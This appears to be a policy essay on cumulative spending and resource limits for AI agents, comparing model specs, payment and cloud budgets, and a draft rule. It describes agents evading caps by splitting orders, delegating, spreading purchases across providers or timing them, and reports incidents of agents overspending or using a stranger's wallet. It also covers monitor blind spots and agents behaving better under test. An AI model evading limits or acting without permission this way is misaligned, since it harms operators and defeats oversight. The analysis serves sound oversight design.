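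The limit applies to each task separately, so if the user asks for another trip the following week, the model can propose another $4,000. Twelve trips would cost up to $48,000 without exceeding any scope. A per-task limit also suits a trip better than a job with no end. In September 2026 OpenAI described "dots", agents that are always on and take continuing responsibility for a user's goals. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set custom rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Such a check can enforce a cumulative limit only if it has access to a running total.

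OpenAI required sub-agents to work under the same scope as the agent that started them, but this could mean that they share $4,000 or that each may spend $4,000. If separate sub-agents book the flights, the hotel and the transport, the second reading allows $12,000. The first reading is more sensible because the user in the example plainly agreed to a single total, but it works only if the sub-agents tell each other what they have spent.

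OpenAI required every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope, but it listed a maximum cost only as an example of what a scope might contain. A timer would have helped only partly in the DN42 case, because Amazon would have kept charging for any servers the agent left running when it stopped.

### The revision of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice.

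One change concerns side effects. The 2025 version required models to keep them small and in proportion to the task, and no user could override this. Side effects included direct spending, wider access to systems or data, delegation to a sub-agent, and even the user's time and money that generating text can use up. In the new version, the principle is a default that a user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on the view of Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for a purchasing agent, since its operator wants it to spend money.

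The new version also includes a note that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, much like the anti-evasion clause in merger law. If a manager must approve orders above $500, an agent that has a sub-agent place half of a $600 order is using delegation to avoid that approval. An agent that places two $300 orders itself isn't delegating, but it still breaks the more general instruction to follow the spirit of a restriction as well as its wording.

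Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI now describes minimising harm partly as considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Forty $500 purchases a day foreseeably add up to $20,000, so a careful model could treat that total as a reason to ask, but OpenAI's description includes no amount at which the model would have to ask.

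It is uncertain how closely models follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model spent test tokens from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after considering whether it had permission. The Spec in force at the time barred hacking without authorisation and told models to treat side effects as real even in a test. OpenAI may have trained the research model less thoroughly on those rules than a released one, but the case shows that a model can consider whether it has permission and still get it wrong.

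### Anthropic's constitution and the Beijing statement

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company's January 2026 rewrite moved from a simple list of rules towards teaching the model how to think. In that version, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. It also hopes Claude will use the power it has with restraint and be willing to refuse power it should not be given.

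Authorisation is a test of the act, like OpenAI's rule on resource acquisition, while restraint is a matter of the agent's character. Mowshowitz sees this as the main contrast between OpenAI, which writes rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises virtue. An agent with the right character might well stop at the six-hundredth server and ask whether anyone wanted so many. But the constitution doesn't give a number of servers, dollars or passwords at which Claude should stop and ask, so an outsider would find it hard to say afterwards that Claude had shown too little restraint.

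The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a broader statement in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, listed red lines that no AI system should cross. One is that an AI system should not act to unduly increase its power and influence. Another is that it should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

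The red line on power is the only one of these texts that is mainly about the result. An agent could cross it through a long series of individually permitted purchases that together gave it undue influence. But the scientists did not define "unduly" or propose a way to measure influence, and their statement is not binding. The red line on copying is much easier to apply, because an investigator can check whether a person approved the copy. Like most rules about single acts, though, it does not limit the total, so a person could approve a thousand copies one at a time.

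### Payment limits, cloud budgets and caps on sub-agents

Technical limits set specific numbers, and some of them work whether or not the agent cooperates. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records a customer's permission in a digitally signed "mandate". A customer who is present can approve a particular basket of goods. If she wants the agent to buy concert tickets while she is away, she can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a time limit.

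A maximum price per purchase does not limit the number of purchases. A signed mandate limits total spending only if it sets an overall budget and someone subtracts each payment from it. Under schemes that Visa and Mastercard announced in April 2025, an agent pays with a token in place of the customer's card number. The bank that issued the card approves or declines every payment made with the token, at any shop, so it can track the total and decline any payment that would exceed the budget. It cannot see what the agent spends with a card from another bank.

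Cloud budgets usually count the charges on one bill over a calendar month. A company can cover several accounts with one budget if they share a bill, but a budget at Amazon does not include what an agent rents from Google. These budgets have mainly been used to alert customers to their spending. Customers can also set up automatic responses, such as shutting down servers, but these depend on billing data that may arrive hours after the spending.

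Coding tools also limit how many agents work at once. Codex, for example, has had a setting for the number of open agent threads. This limits a stock, because a place becomes free whenever a sub-agent finishes. A cap of five would have slowed the 826 tasks that Codex reportedly started from one prompt, but they could still have run a few at a time.

| Limit | What it counts | Window | What happens at the limit | What it adds together |
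|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in OpenAI's scope of autonomy | Money spent on a task | Until the task or the timer ends | The model should stop and ask | Sub-agents, if they share one total |
| Payment mandate with a maximum price | One purchase | Until the mandate expires | The payment should fail | Nothing |
| Spending limit on a card or token | Payments with that card or token | Often a day or a month | The bank declines the payment | All shops, but not other cards |
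| Cloud budget | Charges on one bill | Usually a month | An alert, unless the customer has set up more | Accounts that share the bill, but not other providers |
| Cap on concurrent sub-agents | Sub-agents at work | None, since it counts the present moment | New ones have to wait or fail to start | Sub-agents in one session |

Some rules in use count an agent's total spending, but the most reliable ones total spending by card or bill rather than by agent. For example, a bank adds together the purchases of two agents that share a card, but nobody does this for one agent that uses two cards.

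### Sixty servers under three limits

Suppose a company limits its purchasing agent to $500 per purchase, five tasks at once and $20,000 per calendar month. The agent decides it needs 60 one-year server leases at $400 each, a total of $24,000. Arranging each lease is a separate task that takes an hour, and the agent pays at the start of the task.

The $500 cap on single purchases has no effect, because each server costs $400. The cap on concurrent tasks only slows the agent to five servers an hour, so renting all 60 would take 12 hours. Without that cap, it could have placed every order in the first hour. Only the monthly budget can limit how many servers the agent rents. After ten hours the agent has 50 servers and has spent the full $20,000, so the next order fails if the budget can block payments.

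The cap on tasks is still useful, because it gives the company ten hours in which someone might notice the orders. But it doesn't limit the servers, which keep running after the task that rented them ends.

Small changes in the arrangements let the whole order through.

| Arrangement | Why the budget does not stop the agent | Servers rented | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget blocks payments | It does stop the agent, at the fifty-first order | 50 | $20,000 |
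| The budget only sends an alert, a day late | The agent finishes long before the alert arrives | 60 | $24,000 |
| The agent rents 30 servers from each of two providers, with a $20,000 budget at each | It spends only $12,000 at each | 60 | $24,000 |
| The agent starts at 2 p.m. on the last day of the month | The budget resets at midnight, just before the fifty-first order | 60 | $24,000 |

The agent could make any of these arrangements without trying to evade anything. It might use two providers because one had run short of servers, or start at 2 p.m. because someone gave it the job then.

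If each lease cost $520 instead, the cap on single purchases would stop the first order. That cap is the easiest of the three to get around, because the agent could rent two smaller servers at $260 each. The full $520 would count toward the monthly budget either way.

Even a budget that works perfectly limits only what the agent spends each month, not how much it accumulates. If the agent rents 50 more servers every month, it never exceeds $20,000, but it holds 600 servers at the end of a year. To limit how much computing power its agent controls, a company would need to cap the number of servers the agent holds, as the 5% rule counts the shares an investor holds.

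### Judgment or fixed numbers

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues for judgment because models have to act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A fixed limit can't adjust to the situation. Spending $4,000 may be reasonable for a business trip to London but far too much for an afternoon's research. The creator of OpenClaw was content to use $1.3 million worth of tokens in a month, whereas $453 was too much for dev112.

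A low threshold can also wear out the people who must respond to it. OpenAI warned that users who are asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. A manager who receives 40 requests a day will probably read the fortieth less carefully than the first. An agent that knows its approval limit could also evade it by keeping each order just below the limit, as Ratzlaf did with his cashier's checks.

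Evasion is a better argument against caps on single purchases than against caps on total spending. An agent can get past a $500 purchase cap by splitting an order, but its monthly total stays the same. To get past a monthly cap, it has to find another account or wait for the next month, which is usually harder to do and easier for an investigator to recognise.

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that someone other than the agent can check it. An auditor with the invoices can find in minutes that an agent spent $24,000 against a limit of $20,000, without knowing anything about its reasoning. To find that an agent had unduly increased its power, the auditor would first have to decide what "unduly" means. Someone else can also enforce a numerical limit, as a bank does when it declines a card.

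An agent's judgment is a weak limit on totals if it considers each purchase on its merits, because the fifty-first server may look as useful as the fiftieth. A $500 cap on each purchase has the same weakness. The accounting agent presumably had the same reason for each of its 15,000 paid calls. An agent could do better if it remembered its earlier purchases, and OpenAI's new Spec includes guidance on using memories and other context. But five copies with separate memories would still each see only a fifth of the total.

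The published guidance also gives models little practice with such cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to make difficult decisions. A difficult example would be an agent that has permission to rent servers, has a plausible use for one more, and requests its fifty-first.

Both could be used for the London trip. The model judges from the context that $4,000 is about right, a person agrees, and the figure then becomes a fixed limit that anyone can check. OpenAI wanted scopes in a set format partly so that the platform could enforce and audit them. Outside enforcement matters because a model that misjudges its spending may also misjudge its limit, so something other than the model has to refuse any booking that would take the trip past $4,000.

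## Writing a cumulative limit for AI agents

During 2026, several researchers proposed limits on the total that AI agents may spend or acquire, mostly as software designs rather than laws. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Software that checks each purchase separately cannot detect this. Kurady and colleagues cite the rules on structuring as a precedent, because those rules also cover a series of transactions.

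*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes two ceilings for agents that grant refunds or change credit limits. One caps each action, and the agent must send anything larger to a person. The other caps the rolling total of the agent's actions. For agents that copy themselves, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes total ceilings and a copying policy for the whole collection of agents. No copy could have wider permissions than the agent that made it. The paper calls for simulations to compare this arrangement with others.

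Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, comes closest to the aggregation rules in banking. Chen's subject is insurance. Before an agent makes a payment, places an order or does anything else with outside effects, it would pay a toll for the risk. The insurer adds up the agent's exposure within a boundary, for example one legal entity, one rolling period, one kind of action and one currency. The toll for an action is

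toll = Φ(*E* + Δ*E*) − Φ(*E*)

Here *E* is the exposure so far, Δ*E* is what the action adds, and Φ gives the charge for any total. Each toll starts from the total where the last one ended, so the terms in between cancel when the tolls are added, and their sum depends only on the final total.

Suppose the toll on a cumulative total of *E* thousand dollars is *E*² dollars. A single purchase of $27,000 then incurs a toll of $729. Three successive purchases of $9,000 incur tolls of $81, $243 and $405, also $729 in total. But two separate companies that each buy $13,500 worth pay about $182 apiece, half as much in total. Chen's proof holds only inside one boundary, and Chen accepts that the insurer would need further rules for companies under common control, related parties and agents that act as go-betweens.

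The draft rule below is an illustration that does not appear in any of these works, though it borrows from them and from the laws on cash, shares and mergers. Its amounts are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Adding money to passwords

A cumulative limit measured only in money, the obvious unit, misses some of what an agent acquires. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples. An agent with $20 to spend on a read-only server gets one at the right price, but the server comes with an administrator's credential. An agent allowed one helper signs up for four free ones under four names. A third agent returns a purchase for a refund, but the credential that came with the purchase still works.

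One could instead convert every resource into points and limit the sum. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) does something like this for ability, combining ten measures, such as planning and memory, into one index. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a very low score on one measure pulls the whole index down. That suits a measure of all-round ability but not a limit on resources, because an agent with 10,000 passwords and no money would score zero on a plain geometric mean of the two.

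A simple sum avoids this problem but needs an exchange rate between kinds of resources. If a password counts as $100, 400 passwords count as $40,000, whether they open newsletter accounts or payroll systems. An agent could also stay under the limit by collecting whatever the rate undervalues.

The objection that unlike resources cannot be summed is therefore a good one against a single index, but it doesn't rule out separate limits, which don't require converting one resource into another. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) give an agent separate budgets for tokens, paid calls, web searches, computing time and money, and end its work as soon as it uses up any of them.

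Separate limits can still allow dangerous combinations. Zhu and Wang's design deals with some of these by restricting what an agent may hold at the same time. For example, an agent could be allowed to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. An operator could list a few such pairs but would have to think of them beforehand.

### Flows, stocks and the moment of counting

Money is easiest to limit as a flow, meaning the total over a set period, because every payment has a date. Servers, credentials and running copies are better limited as stocks, meaning the number held at any one time, because they add to what an agent can do for as long as it holds them. A stock limit also doesn't require choosing a time period.

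A spending limit needs a time window, and no single length suits every case. Ye and Tan recount an incident from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. Neither a limit of $10,000 a day nor one of $50,000 over 30 days would have caught it. The operator needed a lower threshold, or a separate one for each task.

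The operator also has to decide when a purchase enters the total. Chen's proof assumes that the total is up to date before the agent's next action, which is not true when cloud bills arrive a day late. Even an up-to-date total can fail to enforce the limit if several agents check it at once. Suppose the limit is $50,000, the total stands at $46,000, and three agents each want to spend $4,000. Each order fits on its own, but if all three go ahead, the total reaches $58,000.

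The remedy is to reserve the money before placing the order, so that none of the allowance is left when the second agent checks it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) does this for tokens by counting outstanding commitments as well as settled use. It returns an unused allowance to the common pool only after the software has verified what the agent used. The same approach would work for refunds. The operator would restore the allowance only once the credential or server was gone, even if the money came back earlier.

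Prices can also change after a check. Kurady and colleagues give an insurance example in which an account with $210,000 of past losses passes a check set at $250,000. A later document adds $75,000, and nobody checks again. A server that bills by the hour could likewise pass a check and then exceed the limit, so the operator should count the expected cost at the time of the order and correct it when the bill arrives.

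### A legal owner for the agents' resources

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. The A-corp would own the money, compute and other property that its agents use. It could make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record who owns it and hold the digital keys that identify it.

The agent in charge of an A-corp would hold its main key and could issue limited permissions to other agents. One copy of the agent might be able to view network settings but not change them, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. A seller would check the permission against the registry, and a purchase that exceeded the permission would fail. Anything an agent did with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not blame a sub-agent for exceeding its authority.

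This would solve much of the attribution problem, because whoever keeps the total would not have to decide how many agents there are. Suppose the main agent starts 17 copies and lets each make purchases of up to $100. If every copy makes 50 purchases of $100 in a month, they spend $85,000 without breaking any copy's limit. All the money comes from one A-corp, so a limit of $50,000 on the A-corp would catch the overspending. It would also do so if the copies started copies of their own.

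The proposal works less well when agents use resources that belong to someone else. An agent could pay another A-corp to rent servers and run them on the agent's instructions. The payment would count towards the spending of the agent's own A-corp, but the servers would be in the other A-corp's name. A limit on servers would have to cover those an agent controls as well as those its A-corp owns, much as the 5% rule counts shares a person controls but holds in someone else's name.

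An owner could also avoid the limit by setting up more A-corps. *How to Count AIs* argues that the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, and notes that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries. But if the limit were $50,000, an owner would need only two more A-corps to spend $150,000. The rule would have to combine A-corps that have a common owner, as merger law does. The registry would make that possible if its ownership records were accurate.

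An agent that copies itself to stolen or donated hardware would be outside the system. *How to Count AIs* argues that such an agent would struggle to buy more compute, because sellers would prefer a customer they can sue. The article concedes that some sellers would rather not ask who is buying, so it calls for the law to require registration and checks.

A cumulative limit can work before A-corps exist. It needs what *How to Count AIs* calls thin identity, a link from each action to a responsible person, and an ordinary company with good records can provide that for its own agents. The article also has the more ambitious aim of identifying agents by their goals so that the law can punish and reward them directly, but a limit on totals doesn't require this.

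### What links acquisitions, and who keeps the count

If an operator's total includes everything its agents acquire, the limit can be applied without determining whether two purchases share a purpose, a step the EU's criteria for linked payments require. Links between purchases matter more when an operator works for many clients or uses several names to hide its identity.

Suppose an agency runs purchasing agents for 40 clients and spends $3,000 a month for each. The agency's total is $120,000 a month, although no client has spent an unusual amount. It makes sense to count the money under the client who provides it, as banks add up cash that different people bring in for the same customer. But the agency's agents may be able to use all 40 clients' passwords at once, so credentials should count toward the agency's total too.

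Zhu and Wang add up permissions across all the names that one party ultimately controls. If that party is allowed one active helper, a second permission document does not entitle it to another. In *Bounded Autonomy*, an agent cannot obtain a new allowance by restarting, changing its identity or renaming a task. Both designs depend on software that correctly identifies which names belong together. Kurady and colleagues warn that without this, better records of each account will not correct the total.

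Who can keep the count depends on where the agents work. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared systems with agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. Within one organisation, the operator can route every purchase through its own software. A marketplace can count what each member's agents buy there. On the open internet, each provider sees only its own sales, so the operator may again be the only one that can add up the purchases.

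A count shared among providers would amount to surveillance of what everyone's agents buy. I think this is the strongest objection to a legal limit, and the history of US cash reports supports it, since investigators never open most of them. Most operators could less intrusively keep their own totals and show them to an auditor, or to a regulator with a reason to ask. The records need only the amount, the kind of resource, the date and the responsible owner. Kurady and colleagues' monitoring system would collect far more, including prompts, file access and what agents write to memory.

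The proposal in *How to Count AIs* would also protect some privacy. A seller would know which A-corp it was dealing with but ordinarily not who owned it, much as a shop accepts a card while the bank knows the cardholder. Private totals are of little use against an operator that lies. Providers would have to share some records to catch an operator that uses several unconnected companies, though perhaps only records of very large purchases, as researchers have suggested for compute.

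### Report, approval or stop

A report doesn't interrupt anyone, but it may come too late, as it would have when the accounting agent ran up its bill in under an hour.

Stopping the agent has drawbacks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that by the time an agent reaches a limit, it may already have spent a great deal or done something irreversible. Shutting it down may also destroy useful work, such as unfinished plans and what it has learned about the task. The agent can also exceed its limit before it is stopped. Ye and Tan's monitor could act only between an agent's calls to its language model, because the number of tokens a call uses is known only after it ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it.

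Approval is a compromise that works best if the agent can carry on with other tasks while it waits. Chen pairs each risky action with a safer one that serves the same intention, so that "pay invoice" becomes a draft payment for someone to approve. An agent at its limit could prepare an order for another server and keep working on the servers it has. The software should tell the manager which limit the agent has reached. *Bounded Autonomy* requires a record of this and does not let the software quietly shrink a request to fit the limit.

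The person who approves each request has to see the total. Kurady and colleagues describe how a series of accurate summaries can lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. They cite a study in which facts that explain how to read other facts fell from 25% of a text to 9% after one round of summarising. A manager who reads "one more server, $400" will probably approve the request, because the summary is accurate but leaves out the total. The request should also include the fact that this is the fifty-first server, and the software that keeps the count should supply that number, not the agent.

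### A draft rule

A short rule that follows from these choices might read:

1. An operator keeps running totals of what its agents acquire. The totals include agents that its agents start and the agents of any company under the same control.
2. The operator counts three things separately: money that agents have spent or committed in the past 30 days, servers they control now, and login credentials they can use now. Free and refunded resources count for as long as an agent can use them.
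3. If an order would take spending above $50,000, or holdings above 50 servers or 20 credentials, the agent may prepare it but not place it until a named person approves a higher limit. The approval states the new limit and ends within 90 days.
4. The named person receives an alert when any total reaches 80% of its limit.
5. An arrangement that moves acquisitions out of the totals does not change how they count. An operator that makes or knowingly allows one in order to avoid a limit pays a penalty.

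A company could adopt the first four points as its own policy, but the penalty needs a law and an authority that can inspect the records.

### Three agents that spend $4,000 a day

One operator runs three agents, and each spends $4,000 a day for ten days. Together they spend $12,000 a day, or $120,000 in all. The table compares three limits, assuming that nobody approves any spending above them.

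| Limit | When the agents reach it | Total spent after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a day for each agent | Never | $120,000 |
| $10,000 a day for the operator | Every day | $100,000 |
| $50,000 in any 30 days for the operator | Day 5 | $50,000 |

The per-agent limit has no effect, because no agent spends even half of it. The operator could double its spending by starting three more agents, and no agent would reach the limit.

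The daily limit for the operator holds back $2,000 a day, but the allowance resets every day. The limit also produces ten requests for approval in ten days, and approving them may become a habit.

Under the 30-day limit, the manager gets an alert on day 4, when the total passes $40,000. On day 5, after spending another $2,000, the agents have to ask the manager before buying more. The manager then makes one decision about the whole total. If the manager refuses, the agents can't buy anything more until day 31, when the first day's $12,000 drops out of the window.

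The 30-day limit gives little protection against sudden spending. A faulty agent could use the whole $50,000 in an hour, whereas the daily limit would stop it at $10,000. An operator that worries about such faults could set both limits, but the agent would be interrupted more often.

A 30-day spending limit also does little to stop agents that spend slowly. Agents that spend $1,600 a day never exceed $48,000 in 30 days, but they spend $584,000 in a year. If they spend the money on year-long server leases at $400 each, they rent four a day and reach the limit of 50 servers on day 13. No limit stops them from spending it on printer paper instead, which seems right.

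### The same rule for a wholesaler

Suppose a wholesaler's agent buys goods for $20,000 every day and sells them at a small profit. It reaches the $50,000 limit on the third day, although it is doing its job. Most operators that reach the limit will probably be like this wholesaler, for the same reason that a test for small cash deposits flags mostly lawful shops. But here the wholesaler's manager approves a new limit of $650,000, and the agent continues.

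The manager would have to repeat this every 90 days, so an exemption may be better. The spending total could exclude goods for resale that come from approved suppliers and go to the wholesaler's own warehouse. Servers, credentials and anything else the agent could use itself would still count. If the agent also started spending $2,000 a day on servers, its counted spending would pass $50,000 on day 26, but the limit of 50 servers would probably stop it sooner.

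Subtracting sales from purchases would leave out growth that a cumulative limit should bring to someone's attention. An agent that buys goods for $600,000 a month and sells them for $630,000 would never come near the limit, even if it spent its $30,000 profit on 75 servers every month, because its net total would never rise above zero.

A broader objection is that growth is normal and any fixed limit eventually penalizes success. A successful firm will outgrow a limit of $50,000. A limit set relative to the firm's own past, such as twice its average monthly spending over the last three months, would allow for growth, but agents that spent 10% more each month would never reach it, and after a year they would be spending about three times as much. The advantage of a fixed limit that a person raises from time to time is that someone has to review the agents' spending. *How to Count AIs* mentions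 a stricter possibility, a licensing system in which an A-corp's permitted size depends on how trustworthy it has been.

### Whether an agent can act for the purpose of evasion

The US ban on structuring depends on a person's purpose, but an AI agent is not a legal person, and it is disputed whether it has purposes. *How to Count AIs* cites "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions", an article by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. But it treats agents as having goals in a purely behavioural sense: they act in complex ways that tend to bring about certain results. An agent can evade a limit in that sense. For example, it has adapted its behaviour to the limit if it places two $300 orders when the approval limit is $500 but would place one $600 order if the limit were $1,000.

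The agent's written reasoning is the natural evidence of whether it is evading the limit, but mentioning the limit isn't enough to show evasion. An agent that writes "the limit is $500, so I will choose the $480 printer" is complying, while one that writes "the limit is $500, so I will order the parts separately" is probably evading.

Reasoning logs can also be incomplete, as two of the Codex cases suggest. Kurady and colleagues note that a monitor that relies on the log cannot detect reasoning the agent never records. Even in a complete log, an agent may give a reason that did not drive its choice, such as that smaller orders arrive sooner. Reid and colleagues add that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last, and that agents' messages to each other could become unreadable to people.

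Investigators can rerun the situation with an agent, which they could not do with Ratzlaf. They could give the same agent the same task 100 times with a limit of $500 and 100 times with a limit of $1,000. If it splits a $600 order in 60 of the runs with the lower limit and 5 of the runs with the higher one, the limit is very likely the cause, even if the log records a different reason. *How to Count AIs* has an accompanying simulation that lets readers watch language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change, which suggests that such tests are practical. The tests would be less reliable if the model or its tools had changed since the event, or if the agent recognised the test and behaved better.

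The draft rule doesn't require any of this evidence to correct the totals. If an agent splits an order, both halves count. If it opens an account with another provider, the purchases there count too, whether it was avoiding the limit or the first provider had run out of servers. The test considers only effects, which is acceptable for the same reason as in the EU's test for linked payments. An innocent operator only has to correct a number and perhaps ask for approval.

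Purpose matters only for the penalty, and the purpose that counts is that of the people who run the operator. A manager acts for the purpose of evasion, in the ordinary sense, if they tell an agent to use three companies so that nobody sees the total, or if they learn that the agent does this and let it continue. If the agent does it unprompted and nobody notices, the penalty for evasion does not apply.

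That gives an operator a reason not to check its agents' totals. *How to Count AIs* predicts that businesses dealing with agents will also avoid checking, since a business that does not check cannot be blamed for what it did not know. The remedy is a separate duty to keep accurate totals, with a fine for failure regardless of intent, like the one investors face for reporting large shareholdings late. The fine would have to be larger, relative to the benefit, than the penalty that Musk's trust paid. The rule would also need to allow for honest errors, because even a careful operator may take a day to discover that an agent has opened a new account.

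### Telling agents the threshold

Keeping a limit secret would make it harder to evade, but an agent that does not know its budget cannot plan to stay within it, and might use up its whole budget on the first half of a job.

Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and check code for 70 programming problems. In one condition, the agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and received regular updates on how much of each they had left. In the other, they had no token budget, up to six rounds and no updates. The agents in the first condition used 90% fewer tokens on average. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

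The informed agents also had fewer rounds, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reduction came from the information. The token budget can have stopped only the longest runs, since even the agents without one averaged about 34,600 tokens. Ye and Tan also cite research in which language models often exceeded a tight budget stated in their instructions. Ye and Tan's design therefore relies on an outside monitor, and the agent's cooperation is helpful but not required.

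I think operators should tell agents their cumulative limits. Knowing a limit does little to help an agent evade it, since splitting an order does not reduce the total, and it makes the agent's later behaviour easier to interpret. If an agent opens a second account just after reaching a limit it knows about, the operator has reason to investigate. An agent that did not know about the limit may have opened the account to get a lower price. The operator can still keep other checks secret, such as which purchases it will audit.

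### Monitors that read the whole sequence

An operator can total its spending with simple arithmetic, but someone or something has to read several harmless-looking requests together to discover that they belong to one plan. Kurady and colleagues argue that making a single-step monitor more accurate cannot solve this problem, because no single step contains the evidence. They cite recent research in which each part of a divided task passed several safety filters, although the whole plan broke security rules. Other studies found similar failures spread across separate sessions or an agent's accumulated memory.

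These findings show what monitors miss when they read one request at a time, but not how often a monitor that reads everything would succeed. Kurady and colleagues give no detection rates for the system they propose. Zhu and Wang tested theirs, and it accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with real software containers, both harmless cases ran to completion and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. But Zhu and Wang wrote the unsafe sequences to break rules already in the system, and every acquisition had to pass through it. The results are therefore good evidence that software can enforce a known limit, but little evidence that it can find a connection nobody has specified.

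Reading whole sequences also has practical problems. The operator has to store much more data, and if an agent or a program deletes the relevant part, no later analysis can recover it. The operator may use another language model as the monitor for judgements such as whether two projects are really one. Kurady and colleagues warn that if that model reasons much like the agent, it may make the same mistake and find nothing wrong. An operator could reduce this risk by choosing a different model from the agent's and giving it the written rule without the agent's explanation of why the projects are separate.
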